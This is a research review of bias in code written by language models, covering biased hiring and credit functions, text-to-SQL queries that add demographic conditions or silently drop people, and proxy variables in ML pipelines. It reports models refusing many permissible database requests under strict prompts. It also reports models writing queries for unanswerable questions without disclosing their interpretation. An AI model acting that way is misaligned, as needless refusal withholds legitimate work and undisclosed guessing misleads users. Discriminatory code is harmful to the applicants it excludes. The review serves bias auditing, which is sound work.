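Here p(g) is group g's share of the points and n is the number of groups. E is 1 if every group gets the same share and 0 if one group gets everything. The two measures combine into

FairScore = R + E − R × E

so a model can get a perfect score either by never using the attribute or by distributing points evenly.

FairScore can make a biased model look fair. It measures a model's balance across many programs, but each applicant faces only one of them. Suppose a model uses sex in half its functions, and those functions give women three points for every one they give men. Then R is 0.5, E is about 0.81 and FairScore is about 0.91. Now suppose every function uses sex, but half of them give men an extra point and half give women one. FairScore is then 1, although each function treats two otherwise identical people differently.

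The refusal rate, or how often a model leaves a protected attribute out of its code, is more informative for a deployer. GPT-4o left race out of essentially all its hiring functions, gender out of 96% and age out of 92%. But 37% of its university admissions functions used gender and 40% used parents' income. Gender also appeared in 43% of its functions for ranking patients, even though the researchers had kept only treatments they considered gender-neutral. Testing only hiring functions would have greatly understated GPT-4o's risk of bias.

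Sun and colleagues tested nine open models with the same benchmark and detection method, including Qwen3, the newest family in any of these studies. With reasoning switched off, the average share of biased programs was 42% for hiring, 64% for admissions and 81% for medical treatment. The highest figure was 97%, for Qwen3-14B on the medical tasks.

Sun and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Du and colleagues. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Du and colleagues found that it left out protected attributes 82% of the time on average, so it used them about 18% of the time. Sun and colleagues labelled 65% of its programs biased. Their detector can label a program biased only if the program uses a protected attribute, so that share should be no higher than about 18%.

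Sun and colleagues may have counted a program as biased if it favoured a group by any attribute, which would explain only part of the difference. On the medical tasks, Du and colleagues' rates of use for the four attributes add up to only 65%, while Sun and colleagues report bias in 78% of programs. The two papers' descriptions of their methods don't explain the rest. Until someone repeats both experiments, *FairCoder* rates are safer for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often a model is biased.

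### Functions run on real data

The tests so far used invented people or none, so they could not measure how many real applicants a biased rule would affect. Chen and colleagues ran each function on an existing dataset, using 1,000 people from German Credit, 26,904 from Adult Income or 2,539 from COMPAS. They tested 100 functions for each combination of model and prompt. For each protected attribute, they calculated the share of people whose result depended on it, which is the causal discrimination score under another name.

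The researchers counted a function as biased if more than 10% of people were affected. They chose this threshold themselves and say that no theory supplies a definitive one. They reasoned that a few per cent might be noise, and took 20% as an upper limit from the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of another group's.

When GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use, as described earlier, the share of its credit functions biased by sex fell from 62% to 21%. It fell to 1% when the researchers asked the model which attributes a credit decision needed before showing it the list. Age affected the results of 94% of the functions when the model could choose, but the paper treats only sex as protected in its credit task.

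GPT-4o's functions were often biased by other attributes even when it could choose. Of its functions for predicting income, 93% were biased by marital status. Of those for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, 82% were biased by age, 74% by sex and 7% by race. Gemini, whose version the paper does not name, had similar scores for age and sex on the reoffending task but a higher one for race, at 20%.

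Part of the difference between age and sex may come from the test. Each person has one alternative sex in the data but several alternative age groups, so the decision has more chances to change when age is tested. The scores show which attributes the functions responded to, but they aren't directly comparable across attributes.

Web access reduced bias in some tests but not in others. With search enabled, the share of GPT-4o's functions biased by marital status fell from 93% to 22%, but the share biased by age in the reoffending task rose from 82% to 100%. An organisation that turns on search in a coding tool should therefore repeat its bias tests.

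### One function with three different labels

The choice of detector can decide whether a program counts as biased. The following function shortlists job applicants using a skills mark out of 10, years of experience and age:

```python
def shortlist(skills, experience, age):
    score = skills + experience
    if 30 <= age <= 50:
        score += 1
    return score >= 12
```

Applicants aged 30 to 50 get an extra point. The point changes the outcome only for applicants whose skills and experience points add up to exactly 11, who would be shortlisted at age 40 but not at 25. Suppose 60 of 1,000 applicants have that total.

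A static scan, which reads the code without running it, labels the function biased because a condition on age changes the score. It would still label the function biased if the pass mark were 100 and the extra point never helped anyone pass.

An execution test might find nothing if it tries only the ages 35, 40 and 45, because every version of an applicant gets the point and no result changes. Taking test values from the code doesn't help, because 30 and 50 both fall inside the favoured range. Huang and colleagues' tool would label the function biased only if it took an age such as 20 or 60 from another program and combined it with a skills mark and years of experience that add up to 11.

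Under Chen and colleagues' method, a test on all 1,000 applicants would find the 60 people whose result depends on age. The function would count as unbiased because 6% of applicants is below the 10% threshold. If 150 applicants had a total of 11, the same code would count as biased.

| Test | Finding | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Static scan | A condition on age changes the score | Biased |
| Execution at ages 35, 40 and 45 | No result changes | Unbiased |
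| Real applicants with a 10% threshold | 6% of results change | Unbiased |

The function is biased under the definition in Huang et al. and Rabbi et al., because changing only a person's age can change the outcome. The static scan correctly flags it. Sun et al. prefer static scans because a test on a limited set of people may never reach the biased branch. But a scan that looks for particular patterns can miss a rule in an unfamiliar form, such as points stored in a lookup table. It also can't show how many people a rule affects.

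The 10% threshold can miss serious discrimination when few people are selected. For example, a function might select the top 10% of men but only the top 2% of women, when ability is distributed the same way in both groups. Changing a person's recorded sex alters the result for the 8% who fall between the two cut-offs, which is below the threshold, so the function counts as unbiased. Yet women's selection rate is a fifth of men's, far below the 80% in the four-fifths rule that inspired the threshold. A deployer using this kind of test should record the number of people affected as well as the biased or unbiased label.

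### Whether the rates apply to ordinary programming

One objection to all these studies is that the researchers gave the models protected attributes. Most programming doesn't involve deciding who gets a job or a loan, and Liu and colleagues themselves observe that the HumanEval problems contain almost no human topics. Even when a program makes such a decision, a programmer might give the model only the relevant information. On this view, a score of 50% shows only how models respond to an unusual prompt.

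The results from German Credit support the objection. GPT-4o's rate of sex bias fell from 62% to 1% as the prompt put less pressure on it to use the listed attributes. The design of SocialBias-Bench may create similar pressure. Its journalist task lists only two relevant attributes, the applicant's university subject and communication skills, alongside protected ones. A model that tends to use most of the information it receives will probably use some of the protected attributes.

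The researchers have a reasonable case that their tasks are realistic. Huang and colleagues point out that recruiters use applicant tracking systems, which are rule-based programs that work with applicants' attributes. Company databases often hold age and sex for legitimate reasons, and a programmer who pastes a table's column names into a prompt gives the model much the same list of attributes as the studies' prompts do. Du and colleagues took their occupations and university subjects from US government statistics and their treatments from a Scottish health service website. Sun and colleagues didn't mention fairness in their prompts because real requests often don't.

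Listing an attribute in a prompt doesn't force a model to use it. When Huang and colleagues told models that they could choose which attributes to use, many programs still included age or gender. In the machine-learning pipelines described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B kept most protected attributes but dropped most useless ones, which also suggests that models treat protected attributes as informative. The models' own associations therefore affect whether they use the protected attributes that a prompt makes available.

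The scores are best read as conditional rates, which measure how often code is biased when it makes a decision about people and the model can see their protected attributes. Estimating the rate for all programming would require multiplying by how often those conditions hold. For example, if one request in 200 asked for code that makes such a decision, half of those requests supplied protected attributes, and 40% of the resulting programs were biased, the overall rate would be 0.1%. The first two numbers are invented, because none of these studies sampled the requests that programmers make. For a company that uses a model to write recruitment software, both conditions may hold most of the time, in which case the conditional rate is the relevant one.

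### The age of the models

No published test of how often models write rules that use protected attributes appears to cover the leading models of late 2026. Liu and colleagues tested Codex, InCoder and CodeGen, which date from 2021 and 2022. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and Rabbi and colleagues tested models from early 2024 or earlier. Du and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Sun and colleagues published their results in October 2026, but their largest model was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, from 2025.

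The older results can't be assumed to hold for current models. Claude-instant-1 had a gender score of 49.10% and Claude 3 Haiku had one of 5.25%, but the scores come from different tasks and tests, so the drop doesn't necessarily show progress.

Across the studies of neutral requests, models usually used race less than age, and newer models may well use more of the other attributes less as well. But a deployer who checks a new model only for race and gender bias in hiring would be testing the cases where earlier models already did best.

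## Bias in generated database queries

Researchers who tested generated functions chose which attributes to list in the prompt. Text-to-SQL models turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard database language. They need the names of the tables and columns to write a working query, so the attributes in the prompt usually come from the database. If the customer table has columns for gender and marital status, the model may see them even when the question is about unpaid bills.

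### From a question to a list of people

Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field, define the task as finding the most probable query Q, given a question q and a table structure S:

Q̂ = argmax Pr(Q | q, S)

In their example, a user asks how many orders a company received in 2023. The model sees the structure of a table called `Orders`, which includes a `year` column. It matches "how many" to SQL's counting function and "in 2023" to the `year` column, then writes:

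```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023;
```

A database query can return a number or a list of people. `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition, so a demographic condition there directly excludes people from the result. Demographics can also affect the result through `JOIN`, which combines tables and may drop anyone without a match, or through `ORDER BY`, which can push a group to the bottom of a ranking.

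Unlike the orders question, a request for "reliable" customers may contain a word with no obvious match in the table. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for text-to-SQL systems, distinguishes vague words from words that refer to information the tables lack. If a table records late payments, "reliable" is vague, since it could mean no late payments or fewer than three. If the table holds only names, ages and marital status, no query can answer the question, and the system should tell the user so. A model that writes a query anyway must either ignore the word or use a column that doesn't measure reliability, such as marital status.

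*FALCON* (2026) calls a condition with no basis in the question a "spurious predicate hallucination". In its example, the user wants all the employees in a department, but the query returns only those whose status is "active". If the company gives staff on parental leave a different status, the query will probably leave out more women than men.

### BiaSpider

*Uncovering and Categorizing Social Biases in Text-to-SQL* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study in this area. Its benchmark, BiaSpider, is an altered version of Spider, a widely used set of questions and databases. Yan Liu also led the study of function headers such as `find_disgusting_people`.

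They first had GPT-3 pick out the tables about people (607 of 1,020) and the questions about people. They then added a column for each of seven demographic dimensions: ethnicity, religion, gender, sexuality, disability, age and politics. A second version of the benchmark also had a column for one specific group in each dimension, and a third had columns for two. The average table grew from 5.5 columns to 12.5 in the first version, 19.5 in the second and 26.5 in the third.

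GPT-3 also rewrote the questions to include a judgemental word. There were 35 negative words, 10 positive ones and four comparatives ("better", "best", "worse" and "worst"). For example, a request for the names of school bus drivers became a request for the names of "dumb" drivers. The tables had no information about these qualities, so the reference query ignored the added word.

Liu and colleagues describe two categories of bias. A *stereotypical correlation* links a judgement, such as "dangerous", to a group, such as Muslims. A *discriminative comparison* treats some people as better or worse than others because of a characteristic such as income or ethnicity. The bias score is the share of queries that use a demographic dimension absent from the question.

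The researchers tested three systems trained on Spider, each built on a small language model of 220 to 374 million parameters. They also tested GPT-3, but only on the third version, using three methods of choosing examples for the prompt. The ranges below cover the types of judgemental word and, for GPT-3, the three methods.

| System | Accuracy on Spider | Bias score, version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
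|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATSQL (BERT) | 65.60% | 39.96–44.82% | 52.03–55.79% | 49.71–53.56% |
| UNISAR (BART) | 70.00% | 11.55–12.93% | 11.83–12.65% | 11.84–12.31% |
| PICARD (T5) | 71.90% | 9.37–10.02% | 9.58–9.97% | 9.22–9.81% |
| GPT-3 | not reported | not tested | not tested | 7.97–10.62% |

RATSQL was only slightly less accurate than UNISAR on the original questions, but its bias score was three to five times as high, which made accuracy a poor guide to bias. The type of word made little difference to the score. RATSQL scored 40.29% for positive words in the first version and 39.96% for one of the two sets of negative words, so the score can't mainly reflect hostility towards particular groups.

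Some of the queries were plainly discriminatory. When asked for "dumb" drivers, PICARD added a condition that kept only Black drivers. Other queries look more like mistakes. When asked for the contact details of a "worse" customer, RATSQL returned the customer's gender, disability and age instead. This query counts as biased, but it didn't exclude anyone because of those attributes.

The added columns made such mistakes likely. In the first version, 56% of the columns in an average table were demographic (7 of 12.5), and in the third version 79% were. A system that chose columns at random would have had a high bias score. The results don't include bias scores for the original, neutral questions on the enlarged tables, which would have shown how much of the bias came from the judgemental words.

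### Whether the findings apply to current models

No published study appears to have repeated BiaSpider on current models. Its scores probably don't apply to them, because the three main systems it tested were tiny by 2026 standards and narrowly trained. Models also respond differently to sensitive columns now. In *Text-to-Refused-SQL*, Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues (2025) added personal data to 319 health databases and counted how often models refused to write a query. With a strict ethical prompt, Llama 2 refused up to 97% of the requests in one category, and 58% of those that needed no personal data. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Phi-4 refused fewer than 1%.

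The underlying weakness persists. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions and the 1,800 sound questions they came from. Some of the flawed questions referred to concepts that matched nothing in the database. With an ordinary prompt, the models noticed 31.9% of the flaws on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 49.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, at 14.7%. When a question was flawed, the models usually wrote a query anyway.

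Warnings helped the models detect flawed questions, but strong warnings also stopped them from answering many sound ones. When the prompt mentioned that the question might contain an error, GPT-6.1-Sol's detection rate rose from 41.7% to 71.7%, and it still wrote queries for 95.5% of the sound questions. When the prompt stated that the question was flawed, the model detected 93.2% of the flaws but wrote queries for only 35.2% of the sound questions.

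These results show that current models often guess when a question has no proper answer, but not how often the guess involves a protected attribute. A repeat of BiaSpider would need to measure that. Liu and colleagues argue that a model should ignore a judgement it has no data for. That works for "dumb", but a manager who asks for reliable customers and gets every customer has also been misled, unless the system explains that it ignored "reliable".

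### An example with twelve customers

Suppose a company keeps the following table. "X" is a gender entry other than F or M, and a blank means the entry is missing.

| ID | Gender | Marital status | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | Married | 0 |
| 2 | F | Single | 0 |
| 3 | F | Divorced | 0 |
| 4 | F | Married | 3 |
| 5 | M | Married | 0 |
| 6 | M | Married | 0 |
| 7 | M | Single | 0 |
| 8 | M | Single | 2 |
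| 9 | X | Single | 0 |
| 10 | X | Married | 0 |
| 11 | | Widowed | 0 |
| 12 | | Married | 1 |

A manager asks which customers are reliable payers. If "reliable" means no late payments, nine customers qualify. But the model writes:

```sql
SELECT id FROM customers
WHERE late_payments = 0 AND marital_status = 'Married';
```

The query returns only four of the nine. The manager never mentioned marriage, and being single doesn't make someone pay late.

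The manager then wants to write to the reliable payers and asks for the same list with a title for each person. The company has a second table, `titles`, with two rows: F is "Ms" and M is "Mr". This time the model leaves out marital status and writes:

```sql
SELECT c.id, t.title
FROM customers AS c
JOIN titles AS t ON c.gender = t.gender
WHERE c.late_payments = 0;
```

An ordinary `JOIN` keeps a row only if it has a match in the other table. X has no match, and in SQL a missing value doesn't equal anything, not even another missing value. The query therefore drops customers 9, 10 and 11 without an error message. The filter `gender IN ('F', 'M')` would drop the same customers.

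| Gender | Customers with no late payments | Left after marital condition | Left after join | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| M | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| X | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The marital condition removes two of the three reliable women but only one of the three reliable men. A counterfactual test on gender would miss this because the query doesn't use gender, but a counterfactual test on marital status would find it, as would comparing women's and men's selection rates.

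The join is harder to catch because it returns three of the four women and three of the four men, so their selection rates are equal, and changing F to M affects only the title. A tester has to try X and a blank entry to see the query drop anyone. Replacing `JOIN` with `LEFT JOIN` would keep all nine customers and leave three titles blank for someone to fill in.

Even a query that excludes no one can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose one woman made two payments and another made ten, and each paid late once. Averaging their late-payment rates gives 30%, while dividing their late payments by their total payments gives about 17%. If the men's rate is 20% by either method, women look less reliable than men by the first method and more reliable by the second.

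Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested how four recent models handle choices like this, but did not test for demographic bias. Each of their 204 tests has one question that leaves the choice open and two that specify it. The models, two from OpenAI (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5), could usually do either calculation when asked for it. When the question left the choice open, they returned both answers in only 15% to 58% of the tests in which they could compute both, and they mentioned the choice in 38% to 70% of all the tests.

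### Why accuracy tests and users miss the problem

Benchmarks usually measure *execution accuracy*, the share of generated queries that return the same result as a reference query. If the test database contains only women and men, with no blanks, the faulty join above returns the right customers and scores as correct. One of Spider's databases, which de Carvalho, Júnior and de Oliveira reproduce in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Text-to-SQL in Brazilian Portuguese and English*, records singers' gender in a true-or-false column called `Is_male`. The column can't record a third gender, so testing on this database can't reveal a query that drops one.

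The reference query can also cause the problem. If its author used an ordinary join, a model whose query kept all nine customers would be marked wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the answers to 156 development questions in BIRD, another standard benchmark, changed under a different interpretation. For 79 of these, both interpretations were valid, and accepting either raised the four models' accuracy from 25% to 57%.

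The BIRD benchmark can reward guessing. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) identifies BIRD questions that can't be answered from the database, including one about discontinued products when the database doesn't record whether a product is still on sale.

An error like the missing customers may never be noticed. Xu and colleagues note that analysts often don't read the SQL behind their numbers, and a query that leaves out three customers still runs without an error message and returns an ordinary-looking list. The manager may send an offer to everyone on it without knowing that anyone is missing, and the people left out have no reason to complain about an offer they never heard of.

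Commercial tools offer some protection against ambiguous questions. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that its classifier marks as ambiguous. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if configured to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent also depends on instructions from the people who configure it. When these tools answer, they give one interpretation and state it. But the request for titles wasn't ambiguous, so a check for ambiguity would probably miss the faulty join.

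### Recommendations and measured evidence

In their survey, Dave and colleagues recommend training models on more varied data and giving more weight to under-represented kinds of question. They also recommend regular audits, for example to check whether a model includes or excludes gender unusually often across similar questions. Their *counterfactual questions* are pairs that differ in one category, demographic or otherwise, such as a region changed from East to West.

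The survey gives no measurements of how well any of this reduces demographic bias. Counterfactual questions are a sensible test, but the tester should compare the two queries as well as their results, since a question about women and one about men ought to return different people. The queries should normally be identical except for the changed value, so an added condition that the women be married would indicate an error.

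Counterfactual questions can't reveal every problem in the customer example. "Which customers are reliable payers?" names no group, so the tester has nothing to swap. The tester has to change the records instead, or check the query for columns that the question gives no reason to use.

Another recommendation is a *semantic layer*, a set of agreed definitions that links the user's words to the database. A company could define a reliable payer as someone with no late payments in the past year, so the model would no longer have to supply its own definition. Dave and colleagues cite results from LinkedIn, where adding a detailed map of the company's data raised the share of correct or nearly correct answers from about 9% to 48%. References to tables or columns that didn't exist fell from about 23% to 1%. These results show better accuracy but don't show whether the queries treated people more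 fairly. A definition that included marital status would put the same bias into every query that used it.

The survey also suggests attaching an explanation to each part of a query and letting users override the SQL in important applications. An explanation such as "married: added to represent reliability" would expose the first fault in the customer example. The second would be easier to miss, because "matched each customer to a title" sounds correct. Counting customers before and after the join would show the loss.

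### Questions in other languages

Query accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. In *IndicDBBench*, Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026) put the same 1,737 questions about Indian public data to four models in English, five Indian languages and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.7. Average accuracy across the models and three prompting methods was 64.6% in English, 58.3% in Hinglish, 55.5% in Hindi and 51.8% in Telugu.

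The table and column names stayed in English, as in the original data, which makes it harder to match non-English words to columns. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. When the prompt included hints about the relevant tables and values, accuracy in Spanish, French and Italian was slightly higher than in English, while the Indian languages still lagged. The gap also depended heavily on the method, averaging 13.0 points with a plain prompt and 3.7 points with a method that supplied the hints and broke the task into steps. Native speakers checked a sample of the machine translations, but translation errors may still have had some effect.

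De Carvalho and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,034 Spider questions in English and Portuguese. When given a written description of the tables, every model was less accurate in Portuguese. The most accurate model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 73% to 68%, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 47% to 36%.

TERMITE is a set of questions written in Italian for ten hand-made databases. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on it of 45.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, 37.6% for ANITA 8B, 36.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.0% for Minerva 7B. TERMITE has no English version, so these figures don't show whether the models do worse in Italian than in English. Except for Minerva, the models' errors were mostly valid queries that returned the wrong result, which a user is less likely to notice than a crash.

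In *Multilingual Text-to-SQL*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 scored about 4% on a benchmark in eight languages, compared with 60% on its predecessor. The new benchmark has much harder tasks as well as different languages, so the drop can't be attributed to language alone.

None of these studies checked whether queries generated from questions in other languages were more likely to add a demographic condition or drop people with missing entries. A company whose staff ask questions in several languages would need to test for that separately, using the same questions and records in each language.

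## Generated machine-learning pipelines and proxy variables

Anyone who reads a query with the condition `marital_status = 'Married'` can see the rule it applies. The code of a machine-learning pipeline lists some columns and a type of predictive model, but the training data determines how much each column counts, so the final rule doesn't appear in the code. A pipeline can therefore treat women and men differently even if no line of code mentions either.

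### From columns to predictions

Suppose a lender asks for code that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. A language model might write:

```python
columns = ["income", "debt", "sex"]
model = LogisticRegression()
model.fit(past_loans[columns], past_loans["repaid"])
chance = model.predict_proba(applicants[columns])[:, 1]
approved = chance >= 0.7
```

The first line is the *feature selection*, the choice of columns from which the predictive model can learn. The `fit` step looks for the weights that best match past loans. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the predicted chance of repayment is

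P(repaid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × sex

Suppose the data records women as 1 and men as 0, and training gives sex a weight of −0.3. A man whose other terms add up to 1.0 has a predicted chance of 73%, so the lender approves him. A woman with the same income and debt has a total of 0.7 and a predicted chance of 67%, so the lender turns her down.

If the past loans were different, training might give sex a weight of zero, and the same code would treat the two applicants alike. A reviewer can't tell from the code which will happen, so a tester has to train the model on the organisation's data and then run the counterfactual test on the trained model.

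### Which columns language models choose

Bui and colleagues tested whether language models leave protected attributes out of the column list. They gave tasks from seven datasets to GPT-5 Mini and nine models with downloadable weights, from CodeGemma 7B to Qwen2.5 72B.

| Dataset | Prediction | Attributes counted as protected |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Violent crime rate of a community | Race, foreign-born |
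| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Race, sex, age |
| Income | Income level | Race, sex, age |
| Employment | Employee performance | Sex, age, city |
| Insurance | Insurance charges | Sex, age, region |
| Credit | Creditworthiness | Race, sex, age |
| Law | Whether a student will pass the bar exam | Race, sex, age |

For each dataset, the researchers prepared 50 versions of the request with help from GPT-5.1. Each version described the available columns in random order and let the language model choose among them. A dataset had at most 11 columns besides the protected attributes and the three useless columns described earlier. The language models had to solve each task once with conditional statements and once with a trained model, such as a random forest or a decision tree.

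The researchers had Gemma 3 27B read each program and list the columns that influenced the prediction. Searching the code for the word "race" would have given false alarms, because a program can load a column and drop it later. One researcher did the same task by hand for 126 programs, and Gemma's answers were 98% accurate.

According to the paper's abstract, protected attributes appeared in 87.7% of pipelines and 59.2% of conditional programs. The body gives 88.3% and 58.7%. It also refers to nine models in some places and ten in others, so the later addition of GPT-5 Mini may explain the difference. Both pairs of figures are averages over individual attributes, so they aren't comparable with the overall scores in the studies of generated functions.

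Gemma 3 27B used protected attributes least, but still included them 71.2% of the time, compared with 98.6% for CodeGemma 7B. Llama 3.3 70B dropped most of the useless columns, so the models were not simply copying the whole list.

Pipelines used the attribute more often than conditional programs did in 178 of the 200 combinations of model, dataset and attribute, and the gap persisted across model sizes. For 42 combinations, the researchers found no statistically significant use of the attribute in conditional programs, although the pipelines did use it. An organisation that tested a model only on if-statements could therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignores race.

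The gap between conditional programs and pipelines widened as the list of columns grew. On the Crime dataset, the researchers varied the number of unprotected columns from 5 to 90. With 5, Llama 3.3 70B used protected attributes in 90% of its conditional programs and 95% of its pipelines. With 90, the figures were 20% and 93%. This is probably because each column in a conditional program needs its own rule, so the model has to be selective, whereas adding a column to a pipeline takes only one more name in a list. Company databases often have dozens of columns, so a test with a short list may poorly predict the conditional code a model would write for them.

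The length of the pipeline mattered less. The models wrote only the data-loading step in one test and a full pipeline with scaling, tuning and several measures of accuracy in another. Both prompts included an instruction not to use protected attributes. Averaged over nine models, the rate was 63% for the short version and 70% for the long one, but three of the nine had a lower rate on the long version.

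### Whether including a column amounts to bias

Bui and colleagues describe their measure as a risk of discrimination. They did not run the generated programs or train the predictive models, so they could not observe any decisions. A trained model may give a protected attribute almost no weight, and a decision tree may never use it. By contrast, an if-statement that subtracts points for a person's race already specifies different treatment. The comparison between 87.7% and 59.2% therefore shows that pipelines include more protected attributes, but not that they discriminate more.

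The prompt may have encouraged some of this by telling models to use only useful attributes. Sex and race do help to predict income in a society where earnings differ between groups, so including them is consistent with the prompt if "useful" means "predictive". The list of protected attributes is also debatable. Age is relevant to expected medical costs, city and region are closer to proxies, and each row of the Crime dataset describes a community, so no individual receives a decision.

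The researchers reply that better predictions alone don't justify using protected attributes in high-risk decisions. Some methods for correcting bias need the protected attribute during training, which would be a better reason to include it, so the researchers read 90 pipelines from the main experiment to check for this. All 90 used the attributes as ordinary inputs, with no correction for bias. The study is therefore good evidence that these models select protected attributes without a stated justification, but the researchers did not measure the effect on applicants.

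### Fairness through unawareness

The pipelines failed the standard of *fairness through unawareness*, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines as holding that an algorithm is fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use protected attributes. Bui and colleagues call this a basic principle established by the research community and cite two papers for it, but neither paper treats it as sufficient. *Counterfactual Fairness* says it has a "clear shortcoming", because the remaining columns can contain much the same information as the protected attributes.

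The other paper, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, offers a better argument for looking at inputs. It surveyed 100 online workers in the United States about which facts were fair to use when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Of these, 95% accepted the number of previous offences, but only 21% accepted race. The figure for race rose to 42% if using it made the prediction more accurate, and fell to 17% if using it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high-risk. Many people evidently care how a decision is made as well as how it turns out. On that view, a lender that uses race in its model has done something objectionable even if the model gives race very little weight.

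As a way to prevent unequal outcomes, though, unawareness has had little support among researchers. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it "ineffective" because of *redundant encodings*, which are ways to predict a protected attribute from other columns. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show why with a short piece of algebra. Let z be the protected attribute and x the other columns. If some function g recovers z from x, then

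f(x, z) = f(x, g(x))

If other variables perfectly predict a protected attribute z, any rule that uses z can be rewritten without it. This is rare, but other variables often predict z partially. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) cites a study of Facebook that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences of his male friends, so deleting the field from his own profile would not have hidden the answer.

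### A postcode rule that passes the counterfactual test

Suppose a lender's program approves everyone in one postcode and nobody else:

```python
def approve(postcode, group):
    return postcode == "1001"
```

The function receives each applicant's group but never uses it, so it passes every counterfactual test on group membership. Suppose that 80% of group A and 30% of group B live in the postcode, and 1,000 people from each group apply.

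| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 800 | 300 |
| Selection rate | 80% | 30% |

The ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. To meet the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, the program would have to approve 640 people from group B.

A machine-learning pipeline can apply a postcode rule that nobody wrote. In an example from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a bank trains a system on twenty years of loan records that don't include skin colour. People in one postcode often defaulted, so the system predicts that new applicants from there will default too. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing those applicants harms one group in particular.

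To judge the rule, the lender needs to know who would have repaid. Suppose that 600 applicants in each group would repay, and that repayment has nothing to do with where they live. The program then approves 480 of the 600 reliable applicants in group A but only 180 of the 600 in group B. Hardt and colleagues propose a criterion for this comparison, called *equal opportunity*:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

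Here the two sides are 80% and 30%, so postcode has no value as a measure of reliability and the disparity has no justification.

If people in the favoured postcode do repay more often, the lender has a better case for using postcode, but postcode may still be a crude substitute for facts about each applicant. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that assesses people by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank's estimates could be right on average for each racial group, yet it could still deny loans to creditworthy people in high-risk neighbourhoods. The remedy is to add relevant columns, and removing race would change nothing because the bank never used it.

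### Finding proxies before training

Removing every column that correlates with a protected attribute is rarely practical. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that nearly every column in common use correlates at least somewhat with such an attribute, including legitimate columns such as education in hiring. An organisation therefore has to decide how much a column may reveal about protected attributes.

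Sharma (2026), who works at the US lender Upstart, reports in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders often look for columns highly correlated with protected traits and sort columns into green, yellow and red lists. But correlation can miss a column that reveals the trait for only a few people. Suppose a population has equal numbers of women and men, and 2% of the women and none of the men belong to a women's professional association. The correlation between membership and sex is only about 0.10, yet every member is a woman, and a flexible predictive model could learn to treat members differently.

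Sharma therefore divides a column's values into regions and finds the region with the highest share of people from the group. The test flags the column if that share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population. B is the required strength of evidence, or how many times as common the region must be among the group's members as among everyone else. Using B avoids a problem with fixed thresholds. A fixed threshold of 95% requires evidence of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so proxies for small groups would usually escape. If B is 19 for both, the threshold for the smaller group falls to 37%.

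The test doesn't replace a comparison of outcomes. In the postcode example, 900 applicants live outside the favoured postcode, and 700 of them (78%) belong to group B. Living outside it is 3.5 times as common in group B as in group A (70% against 20%). A lender that set the limit B at 19 would therefore accept postcode as an input, even though the program rejects most of group B and only a fifth of group A. The test also covers only one column at a time. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that a combination of features, such as someone's browsing history, can also reveal gender.

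Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged column instead of dropping it. For example, the length of an applicant's credit history helps predict repayment but can reveal that the applicant is old. Capping the recorded length would hide which applicants are oldest while keeping some of the useful information. In experiments on artificial data and one public dataset, a more general version of this method made columns less revealing and gave better predictions than removing them.

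No published study appears to have measured how often language models include proxies in the pipelines they write. Bui and colleagues count city and region as protected attributes but otherwise leave the question to future work. On their measure, a model that dropped race from a credit pipeline but kept postcode would score perfectly for race.

### When removing the column makes errors worse

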